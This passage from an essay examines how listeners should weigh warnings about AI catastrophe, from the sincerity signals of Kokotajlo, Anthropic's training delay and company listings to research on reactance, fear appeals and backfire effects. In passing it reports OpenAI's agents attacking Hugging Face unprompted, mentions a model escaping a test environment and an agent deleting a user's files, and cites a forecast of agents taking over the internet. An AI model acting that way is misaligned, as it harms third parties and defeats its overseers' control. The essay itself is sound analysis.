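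It isn't clear that Kokotajlo lost the money in the end. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never "clawed back anyone's vested equity", according to Business Insider, and after a public outcry the company released most former employees from the agreements. But his sincerity should be judged by what he expected when he refused to sign, and he couldn't have counted on the outcry. An insincere person would have signed, and so would many sincere people, so his refusal suggests that he felt strongly.

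He refused more than two years ago, and he now runs the AI Futures Project, which gives him a professional stake in people taking the danger seriously. His refusal remains a reason to think he means what he says, but he could still become attached to a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks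 "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model and got a much smaller estimate. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

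These two numbers measure different things. The forecast is about how much time the rest of the world gains, whereas a signal's value depends on how much the speaker loses. Anthropic could lose ruinous sums from a delay that did almost nothing for anyone's safety. Outsiders can't easily see how much it lost from this one. In StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time and computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that somebody inside would expose so public a deception. That is a fair point, since the company's staff have shown that they will speak up, but it applies only to an outright lie. If the pause just happened to come at a convenient time, staff would have no deception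 to expose.

Investors don't seem to have thought the delay would cost much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as the same essay contained a plan for legislation, but a serious commercial sacrifice should have lowered the price.

An insincere company would probably have done something quite similar, announcing a pause that outsiders can't check, setting a date to end it and keeping the research going. A listener should therefore raise her estimate of Anthropic's sincerity only a little because of the delay.

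Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This promise attracted less attention but could be a better signal, because the company would have to accept the delay again with every such model. Lifland also expects it to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI progress accelerated, the median delay in the group's model would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

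In September, before either promise, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had asked for something firmer. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. He was talking about safety, but predictability and verification would also make a slowdown more convincing. A company can't time a pause to suit itself if it has fixed the rule in advance, and it can't fake one if outside evaluators can see what its computers are doing.

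Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks AI companies should stop altogether, was scathing about the 14-day wait. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control. Six 14-day waits would then gain humanity 84 days, less than three months. He also objects that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one alone.

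Häggström may be right that this is morally indefensible, but it is poor evidence that Amodei is insincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all stopped. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of someone who thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if their own company moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. To that person, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. A sincere executive who believed this would carry on just as an insincere one would, although executives also have an interest in believing such numbers.

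### The stock market listing

Anthropic's listing came eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already argued that Amodei failed a test of sincerity by not postponing the planned listing. An insincere executive would certainly have gone ahead, but a sincere one might have too, if he thought that Anthropic had to stay at the frontier to influence the industry and needed the money to stay there. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*, found $265.6 billion of fixed computing payments in the listing plan. The listing should therefore lower a listener's confidence in Amodei somewhat, but less than Karpf suggests.

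Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's listing looks better by the same test. But a company with other reasons to wait would also have an incentive to cite safety.

The listing may matter more for how people should interpret Anthropic's future behaviour. According to Linford, the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder votes through a single share held by a company, so they can't easily blame outside shareholders for outvoting them if Anthropic fails to slow down. Because the computing payments are fixed, a long halt in training would be extremely expensive. The expense makes a long halt less likely, but also a much more convincing signal if it happens.

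In his November essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. A listener should count only the sacrifices that Anthropic could have avoided.

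### When many people give the same warning

Twenty warnings seem to be much stronger evidence than one, but only if each person could have been wrong without the others being wrong too. The disinterested speaker who raised the listener's belief from 20% to 69% multiplied her odds by 9. A second disinterested speaker who had reached the same view independently would multiply them by 9 again, raising her belief to 95%.

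Now suppose the two speakers had the same teachers and are friends. If the first is mistaken, the second will make the same mistake, say, 60% of the time. If the danger is real, the second still warns 90% of the time. The second warning multiplies her odds by only 1.5, raising her belief from 69% to 77%.

Many of the best-known people who warn about AI have worked together. Alexander quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. Kokotajlo and Coxon later worked at OpenAI too, so the four men's warnings are less separate than they could seem to a newspaper reader, who sees a chief executive, a board member, a forecaster and a whistleblower. They may have become worried because they all saw the same alarming things at OpenAI. Even so, the listener should count what they saw roughly once.

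The same caution applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories work at a few firms and know many of the same people and results. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. They do know more than outsiders about unreleased models, so their statement deserves some weight, but far less than 1,386 independent opinions would.

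Amodei's September essay produced another apparent consensus. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reproduces a timeline in which endorsements from Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all arrived within nine hours. Mok thought the replies "almost seem coordinated", though he didn't immediately doubt that the men were sincere. Whether or not they coordinated, all three were reacting to one essay and hadn't separately investigated its claims that Saturday. Agreement counts for more from someone with good reasons to disagree, so Musk's endorsement is probably the most informative. He competes with Amodei and had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls to slow down.

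Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving's next wave of money, $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' share sales. This gives safety groups a reason to want AI companies to do well, so a finding that embarrasses one of those companies goes partly against their interest, even though a suspicious listener might expect such funding to encourage alarm.

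Surveys can add the views of researchers outside the companies, though many of those researchers will have read the same papers and heard the same arguments.

### People who profit from reassurance

The same calculation works for reassurances. Suppose that an investor in AI would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. His reassurance should lower the listener's belief in the danger from 20% to only about 14%. Reassurance from a disinterested expert who would call dangerous AI safe just 10% of the time should lower it to about 3%. If the listener hears both the investor and the executive who profits from alarm, their statements cancel out and her belief stays at 20%.

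Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun were both running AI businesses when they played down the danger, so their reassurances should count for less for the same reason. LeCun can reply, as Amodei can, that he held his views before he had his company. But he spent many of those years at Meta, which also had an interest in people staying calm.

Other technology bosses have been dismissive too. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped. If alarm were a reliable way to make money, more of them would probably have tried it. This is a reason to put the figure for false alarms by AI executives below 60%, though alarm may be more profitable for a company like Anthropic, which has built its reputation on caution.

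Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has spent tens of millions of dollars during the 2026 elections campaigning against candidates who want stricter rules for AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife initially promised it $50 million. Even donations this large aren't much evidence that the donors believe AI is safe. An investor who privately thought AI was dangerous might give the same amount, because weaker regulation could repay it many times over. Brockman has since backed away from the fund after intense criticism, according to a New York Times report described in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). This isn't much evidence that he has changed his mind either, since withdrawing saves him money and may quiet his critics.

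A company that really thought its AI was safe could send a better signal by accepting strict legal liability for any damage its models do. Liability would cost the company a lot only if it were wrong, so a company with private doubts would hesitate to accept it. Karpf expects that companies facing strictly enforced liability for their products' hacking would quickly slow themselves down, which implies he thinks they have doubts. The signal would be weakest for the largest dangers, because a company can't lose more than it owns and nobody could sue it after human extinction.

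## Whether warnings backfire, and what in the wording provokes resistance

Commanding language in a warning annoys people, and some start looking for reasons why the speaker is wrong, but it rarely pushes them towards the opposite belief. Psychologists and political scientists have looked many times for this backfire effect, in which a warning strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. They mostly studied messages about health and misinformation, so the evidence bears only indirectly on warnings about AI.

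### How reactance works

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. His idea, which *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* restates, was that people who see a freedom threatened or removed feel driven to get it back. When the threat comes from a message, the process has four steps:

1. The listener believes that she is free to do or think something.
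2. She takes the message as a threat to that freedom.
3. She gets angry and argues against the message in her head.
4. She rejects the message, turns against the person who sent it, or does the very thing she has just heard she shouldn't.

A translator who has built his business around an AI model might read that everyone must stop using such models at once. He had thought that whether to use one was his own decision, so he feels pushed, remembers some failed predictions of doom and decides that the writer is a crank. He might have taken the same facts more seriously from a friend who left the decision to him.

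A warning can provoke reactance even if it doesn't call for action. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* points out that people also value the freedom to hold an opinion, to change it, and to avoid taking a position. Someone who would rather not have a view on human extinction may resent being told that she needs one.

In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested messages about flossing and drinking to see whether anger and counter-arguing are separate reactions. They concluded that researchers should treat the two as one reaction because they are so intertwined, and Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies, supported that conclusion. Researchers still measure the perceived threat to freedom separately, because it comes before both anger and counter-arguing. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with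 4,013 participants, one item for the threat was "The message tried to make a decision for me," and one for anger was "This message makes me feel irritated."

### Which words set it off

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants, most of which compared a forceful message with a gentler one. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) lists the features that made messages forceful: commands such as "must" and "have to", sweeping assertions, exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. The gentler messages used words like "could" and "consider". People who read the forceful versions felt a greater threat to their freedom, and people who felt this threat were angrier and had more negative thoughts. But the link between those reactions and rejecting the advice was fairly weak. The results also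 varied widely between studies, and the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted.

Another meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), makes it possible to estimate the cost of forceful language. Across 33 studies, such language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. Anger in turn had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion, and negative thoughts had one of −0.18. Multiplying along each path gives:

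through anger: 0.21 × −0.23 ≈ −0.05

through negative thoughts: 0.17 × −0.18 ≈ −0.03

Adding the two probably counts part of the same reaction twice, but even their total, −0.08, accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how much people were persuaded. This estimate is rough because it assumes that anger makes people reject a message. Some of them may have got angry because they already disagreed with it, in which case forceful wording reduces persuasion even less.

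The same meta-analysis found no significant difference in reactance between messages about what people would gain by following the advice and messages about what they would lose by ignoring it. So describing losses, which AI warnings can't avoid, doesn't seem to provoke reactance by itself.

Experimenters have sometimes used language that few real campaigns would use. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* criticises an earlier organ donation study for a message that opened with "Stop the denial!" and told readers that a reasonable person would consent. If messages this heavy-handed have only a small effect on persuasion, a single "must" in a newspaper column probably has an even smaller effect.

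Messages provoke less resistance when they give a reason. In *Don't touch that dial*, about 500 people judged messages about changes to the settings of a smart thermostat. When the message explained the change, average anger fell from 1.77 to 1.49 and negative thoughts from 2.83 to 2.44. The wording of the message accounted for about 13% of the variation in people's sense of threat, 8% in their anger and under 5% in their negative thoughts. Wording seems to affect people's first reaction more than what they go on to think.

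Politeness also helps. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot commented on the choices of 158 people, such as ordering a salty meal against dietary advice. Polite comments provoked less anger and felt less like a threat to freedom, but the researchers found a trade-off between politeness and how engaging the chatbot was. A campaigner who needs to catch strangers' attention online may therefore accept some irritation.

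Resistance also depends on what a warning asks for. *When communication meets reactance*, a post on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, reports research by Bilfinger and colleagues (2026) on climate messages. People felt that appeals to change their own behaviour threatened their autonomy more than messages about political measures did. Most AI warnings ask for laws, tests or a pause, not for changes in readers' habits. If the climate finding carries over, these warnings should provoke less reactance in the general public than advice about meat or flying does. Founders of AI start-ups may react more strongly, because they have much more to lose from a pause than most readers.

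Some listeners may feel that AI itself is the threat to their freedom. Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people for *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions* and found that the more autonomous people thought their AI applications were, the more threatened they felt. To these listeners, a warning about losing control to AI could sound like a defense of their freedom, unless the speaker also sounds like someone who wants to take it away.

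### Spotting an attempt to persuade

People can also resist a warning without feeling that it threatens their freedom. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright coined the term "persuasion knowledge" for people's beliefs about how others try to influence them. People use these beliefs to resist influence. A shopper who has learned that "last chance" sales happen every month takes the next one less seriously, even though she doesn't feel coerced by it.

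*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats fear of deception and threats to freedom as separate motives for resistance, and the two need different remedies. If Dario Amodei politely suggests that laboratories accept outside evaluators, listeners have little reason to feel ordered around. But a listener who thinks he is promoting Anthropic will still discount the suggestion, and may see his politeness as part of the sales pitch.

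An open intention to persuade can provoke both kinds of resistance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposing side of that issue, which planned to contact people either to inform them or to change their minds. Those who read about changing minds felt a greater threat to their freedom, by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain on a seven-point scale. They also thought worse of the organisation responsible, by about 0.4 points in each country. They were slightly less willing to take part, but in the United States this difference could be due to chance. The participants only imagined being contacted, so the experiment doesn't show whether the campaign would have changed their minds.

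Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, measured how much persuasion knowledge reduces a speaker's influence. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political question with an AI model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that such models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. Without the warning, people moved about 8 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that movement by 48%. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

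When David Sacks calls AI warnings a "psyop", he gives his listeners a warning about the people behind them, similar to those Orchinik and Rand tested. If it works as those did, it could halve those people's influence. Sacks also wouldn't need to describe the supposed scheme in detail, since a general warning worked about as well as a specific one. But this is an inference from conversations with chatbots about contested political questions, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when the dispute is about facts.

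But suspicion doesn't always reduce influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but they ended up about as sure they were right as people who hadn't seen it, and no more willing to apologise. Flattery may be unusual because people enjoy it even when they recognise it. People don't enjoy warnings about extinction in the same way, and outsiders often have to take AI warnings on trust, so suspicion probably reduces the influence of those warnings more.

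### Fear, and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following advice. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with about 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the average person who saw one ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the people in the comparison groups.

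Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Their evidence did not support the theory that very frightening messages make people switch off and so work less well than moderately frightening ones. They also tested three predictions about messages that mention death, which appeared in 89 of the 248 samples, and found support for none of them.

The messages worked better with an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages without one still worked, rather than doing the harm some theorists had predicted. Kim Witte and Mike Allen had reported in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) that strong fear combined with little efficacy produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject. Both findings can be true if some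 people become defensive while the audience as a whole still moves a little towards the advice.

Efficacy is a serious problem for extinction warnings. A doctor who frightens a smoker can prescribe nicotine patches, but a reader frightened by an extinction warning can't stop OpenAI from training a model. The remedies campaigners propose, such as a treaty with China, depend on governments, and two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately. Speakers can also undermine readers' sense of efficacy by being honest. Evan Hubinger, for example, wrote that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which gave readers a reason to be afraid without suggesting that anything would work.

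*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a hint that warnings can backfire. In the study, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading unedited extracts from articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society, but they were also less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. The second result was about 37 times as likely if their confidence had changed as if it hadn't. People who warn about AI often propose safety testing, so a frightening article may make readers doubt one of the main remedies. However, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, and this comparison had no control group.

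Extinction warnings also tend to lack a personal connection to the reader, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists among the barriers to engaging with stories about extinction. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were more effective when they emphasised the reader's own risk as well as the severity of the danger. A message about breast cancer, for example, can tell a woman that she is at risk herself.

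Fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people could do once, like getting a vaccine, than when they recommended something people had to keep doing, like exercising. This is encouraging for campaigners who ask people to write to a member of Congress about a bill, which is a one-off act. The appeal still needs an honest efficacy statement, which is that one letter matters very little but many letters sometimes matter.

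### Looking for the backfire effect

The idea that corrections backfire comes mostly from experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. They gave American university students mock news stories containing a misleading political claim, and added a correction to some students' versions. In one experiment, with 130 students, the correction cited an official report that Iraq had held no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read it became more likely to think that Iraq had had the weapons. In another, 36% of conservatives who saw no correction believed that President George W. Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue, compared with 67% of those who read one.

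These results became famous, but the effect was inconsistent even in Nyhan and Reifler's own data. They repeated the weapons experiment with different wording and found no backfire among conservatives as a whole. A correction about stem cell research also did not backfire among liberals. Each experiment had fewer than 200 students, only some of them conservative, so a few people could have changed the results a lot.

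Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected claims on 52 issues, including partisan questions on which backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that backfired. Nyhan himself later wrote that backfire effects are very rare.

Research on climate change shows that people can resent a message without shifting their views against it. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled studies in which people learned that climate scientists agree with one another. They concluded that these messages may provoke reactance in conservatives, but found no evidence of backfire. This is probably the closest parallel to AI warnings in the older research, since it also involves experts warning a partly distrustful audience about a global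 danger.

Warning labels on false news provide a harder test, because they come from fact-checkers whom many Americans consider biased. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts, with some participants seeing labels on most of the false ones. On average, the labels reduced belief in the false posts by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among those who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Martel and Rand's own summary, *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), concludes that the labels do not backfire.

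The researchers suggested two explanations, according to the British Psychological Society. People may accept a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about looking foolish if they share a labelled post. Only the first would help someone who warns about AI, because it implies that people can still believe a distrusted speaker on a specific point.

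Distrust of fact-checkers roughly halved the effect of labels on belief, and Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved the effect of a chatbot's arguments. The similar numbers may be a coincidence, but in both cases suspicious people's beliefs shifted less than other people's, without shifting in the opposite direction.

More recent experiments also suggest that corrections don't tend to backfire. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) finds that warnings can work even when the fact-checkers have a political leaning, though *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on which labeller works best as mixed. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with an AI model that answered their specific reasons, and belief fell by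 about a fifth on average. If corrections tended to backfire, committed believers who had to defend their theory for three rounds should have become more convinced. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how such dialogues reduce belief, using a newer model and a comparison group that chatted about subjects like firefighters or cats and dogs.

People who hear an uncompromising AI warning don't necessarily become more resistant to it. In March 2026, 89 people filled in the same survey before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised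 it. These people had chosen to attend, so the results don't show how a hostile audience would respond, and the survey had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend.

### When a warning makes people doubt the truth

A warning can do damage without backfiring. In the autumn of 2022, researchers showed mock Facebook posts to about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw fact-checks, some saw tips on judging the news, and others saw news coverage that treated misinformation as a problem. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims on a four-point scale.

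Most of the posts reduced belief in the false claims, but many also reduced belief in the true ones. In the United States, a fact-check that named the politician responsible lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true claims by 0.11. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true claims almost as much as in false ones, by 0.13 points compared with 0.14. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant, and those in the United States had all disappeared a week later.

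The loss is more serious than it sounds because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose someone reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones after seeing the news coverage, and the American averages apply to every story. Her belief falls by a total of about 0.7 points across the false stories (5 × 0.14) and about 12 points across the true ones (95 × 0.13). The effect fades quickly, so this would matter mainly for people who hear such warnings constantly.

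Fact-checks did better than general alarm, probably because they gave people a particular claim to disbelieve. The same may be true of AI warnings, though nobody has tested it. A campaigner who tells people that AI companies can't be trusted about anything might make them doubt a company's accurate report that its model had escaped from a test environment. Explaining why a particular statement is false would be less likely to do this.

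### The missing experiment on AI warnings

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures reactance to warnings about AI catastrophe. Researchers could easily run one by giving people the same facts about AI in commanding and non-commanding versions, then asking the standard questions about threatened freedom, anger and negative thoughts. For now, claims about how commanding AI warnings affect people rest on research into smoking, drinking, organ donation, thermostats and the climate.

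In the closest experiment, a frightening article about AI did not backfire on average. For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Johanna, an Oxford master's student, divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three read an article about how AI could cause a catastrophe, in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, and the fourth was a control group. The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

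Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which limited its effect. Some may have been resisting it, but Johanna measured credibility rather than anger or a sense of lost freedom, so they may just have thought it exaggerated. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, partly because they thought regulation would be more effective, which fits the research on efficacy. The fearful article did most to increase support for a six-month pause. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences, and she cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

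People who reject AI warnings often have reasons unrelated to freedom or motive. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* later examined objectors' explanations and found that the most common, given by 36%, was that other priorities mattered more. Climate change came up especially often, and softer wording would not satisfy someone who thinks it is more urgent.

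### Rewriting a commanding warning

Here is an invented warning that contains most of the triggers from the health studies:

> You must demand a halt to AI development now! In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company without anyone asking them to. Dario Amodei fears that within a year more capable agents could take over the entire internet. We have no choice, and no reasonable person would refuse to act.

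The next version keeps both facts word for word and still mentions a halt:

> In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company without anyone asking them to. Dario Amodei fears that within a year more capable agents could take over the entire internet. That is why I think AI development should halt. If you agree, you could write to your representative in Congress. You may also decide that I am wrong.

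| Change | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| "You must" becomes "you could" | Health messages |
| "We have no choice" becomes an open choice | Health messages |
| The insult to people who disagree disappears | Organ donation messages |
| The reason comes with the request | Thermostat messages |
| The reader gets one thing to do, once | Fear appeals, mostly about health |

The rewritten version softens only the request. In it, the agents still "attacked" the other company, and Amodei's fear is as alarming as before. Saying that the agents had "interacted unexpectedly" with the company would mislead readers, and nothing in the research suggests that it would reduce reactance. The writer also states their aim openly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results suggest that this openness has a drawback, but a reader who discovers a hidden aim has a much better reason to distrust the writer.

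A real event may persuade people better than a famous name. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that summer in which warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives. When the researchers replaced the three men with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, the danger stopped sounding like fearmongering. These were small group discussions, and the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time. Still, the rewritten warning would probably persuade conservatives almost as well without Amodei's forecast. A reader who thinks he is trying to sell AI can dismiss his forecast however politely the rest is worded.

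## Choosing who gives the warning

Leaving Dario Amodei's name out of a warning only postpones the problem, because somebody still has to sign the column or testify before the Senate. Campaigners can turn to company leaders, employees who have resigned, academics, officials, clergy, local figures or ordinary users of AI. None of these speakers is strong on all three of competence, honesty and goodwill.

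### The available speakers

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's figures, also asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. They trusted university researchers and international bodies most, ahead of company leaders. One in five people trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Some of the people most ready to believe in the danger are therefore also the hardest to reach, whoever gives the warning.

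University researchers don't have this advantage with every audience. The 15% of people who knew least about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers just as much.

For other speakers, the best evidence is about their profession in general. In Gallup's regular poll on the honesty and ethics of professions, 76% of Americans rated nurses high or very high in 2024, compared with 30% for clergy and 8% for members of Congress. The last column of the table below gives survey results, and the other columns are judgements.

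| Speaker | Competence on AI | Honesty and goodwill | Measured trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | High, including on unreleased models | They sell AI | 24% trust them a lot or some (Quinnipiac) |
| Employees who resigned | High, but soon out of date | Better if leaving cost them money | No survey found |
| Academics | High, but mostly on released models | Most have no AI product to sell | Among the most trusted on AI safety (Bryson Gillette) |
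| Members of Congress | Usually low | Listeners suspect party motives | 8% rate their honesty highly (Gallup) |
| Clergy | Usually low | No product to sell | 30% rate their honesty highly (Gallup) |
| Local figures and ordinary users | Limited to what they have seen | Little to gain | No survey found |

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people who trusted the government more were more inclined to support regulation. If that still holds, the people most likely to believe a company leader such as Amodei when he asks for restrictions are among the least likely to want them. An official who proposes the same restrictions has an advantage with people who trust the government, because they are already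 more inclined to support regulation.

It also matters which official speaks. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) reports on five surveys of Finns during the pandemic. Trust in science and in the main scientific institutions stayed high throughout, while trust in the health ministry fell early on. This is a reason to let a government laboratory's scientists, rather than a minister, present their test results. That wouldn't persuade everyone, since supporters of the right-wing Finns Party were less likely to trust either the ministry or the public health institute.

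Employees who resign bring inside knowledge, but it goes out of date quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he never worked there on the models that attacked Hugging Face two years later. He can describe how the company treated safety concerns while he was there, but he depends on other people to learn how it behaves now, much as a journalist does.

A pastor or a mayor can describe how chatbots have affected local teenagers, or what a data centre did to the town's electricity bills, and neighbours can check what they say. But pastors and mayors can't say much about whether AI will escape human control. Similarly, an ordinary user whose AI agent deleted her files can describe that incident well, but it doesn't qualify her to speak about extinction. These speakers do best when they keep to what they have seen and bring in a researcher for other questions.

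### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could be persuasive. They showed students versions of a newspaper interview with a convicted criminal, Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano. He persuaded nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but when he argued for stricter ones he was about as persuasive as a respected public official who made the same argument. He had nothing obvious to gain from stricter courts, though the students had no more reason to like him when he argued for them.

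Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken worked out the reasoning behind this in 1978. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting company. Some had first learned that he had business ties or a pro-business audience, and others that he had an environmentalist background or audience. The speech persuaded people more when it contradicted their expectations.

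Listeners seem to reason in three steps:

1. They predict what the speaker will say from his background and his audience.
2. If he says it, his background or his audience is enough to explain the speech, and they learn little about the river.
3. If he says the opposite, they look for another explanation, and the likeliest one is that the facts forced him to.

Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias that listeners look for. A speaker's background may have given him a one-sided view, or he may know better and be telling his audience what it wants to hear. Listeners who suspect the second kind also doubt his sincerity. For example, a listener might think that an AI safety researcher who has spent ten years among worried friends is honest but one-sided, and that an AI executive talking to investors is saying whatever will raise money.

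Whether an AI company's warning goes against its interest depends on whom the listener thinks it is for. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, describes such warnings as effective for raising funds but frightening to consumers. Several chief executives privately told Axios they were nervous that hostility to AI could grow into a movement to ban it. David Sacks complained that they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", which doesn't fit the view that the warnings are a sales pitch. A listener who thinks of customers will hear Amodei as arguing against his own interest, something like the criminal who wanted stricter courts, while one who thinks of investors will hear him as serving it, like the criminal who wanted lenient ones.

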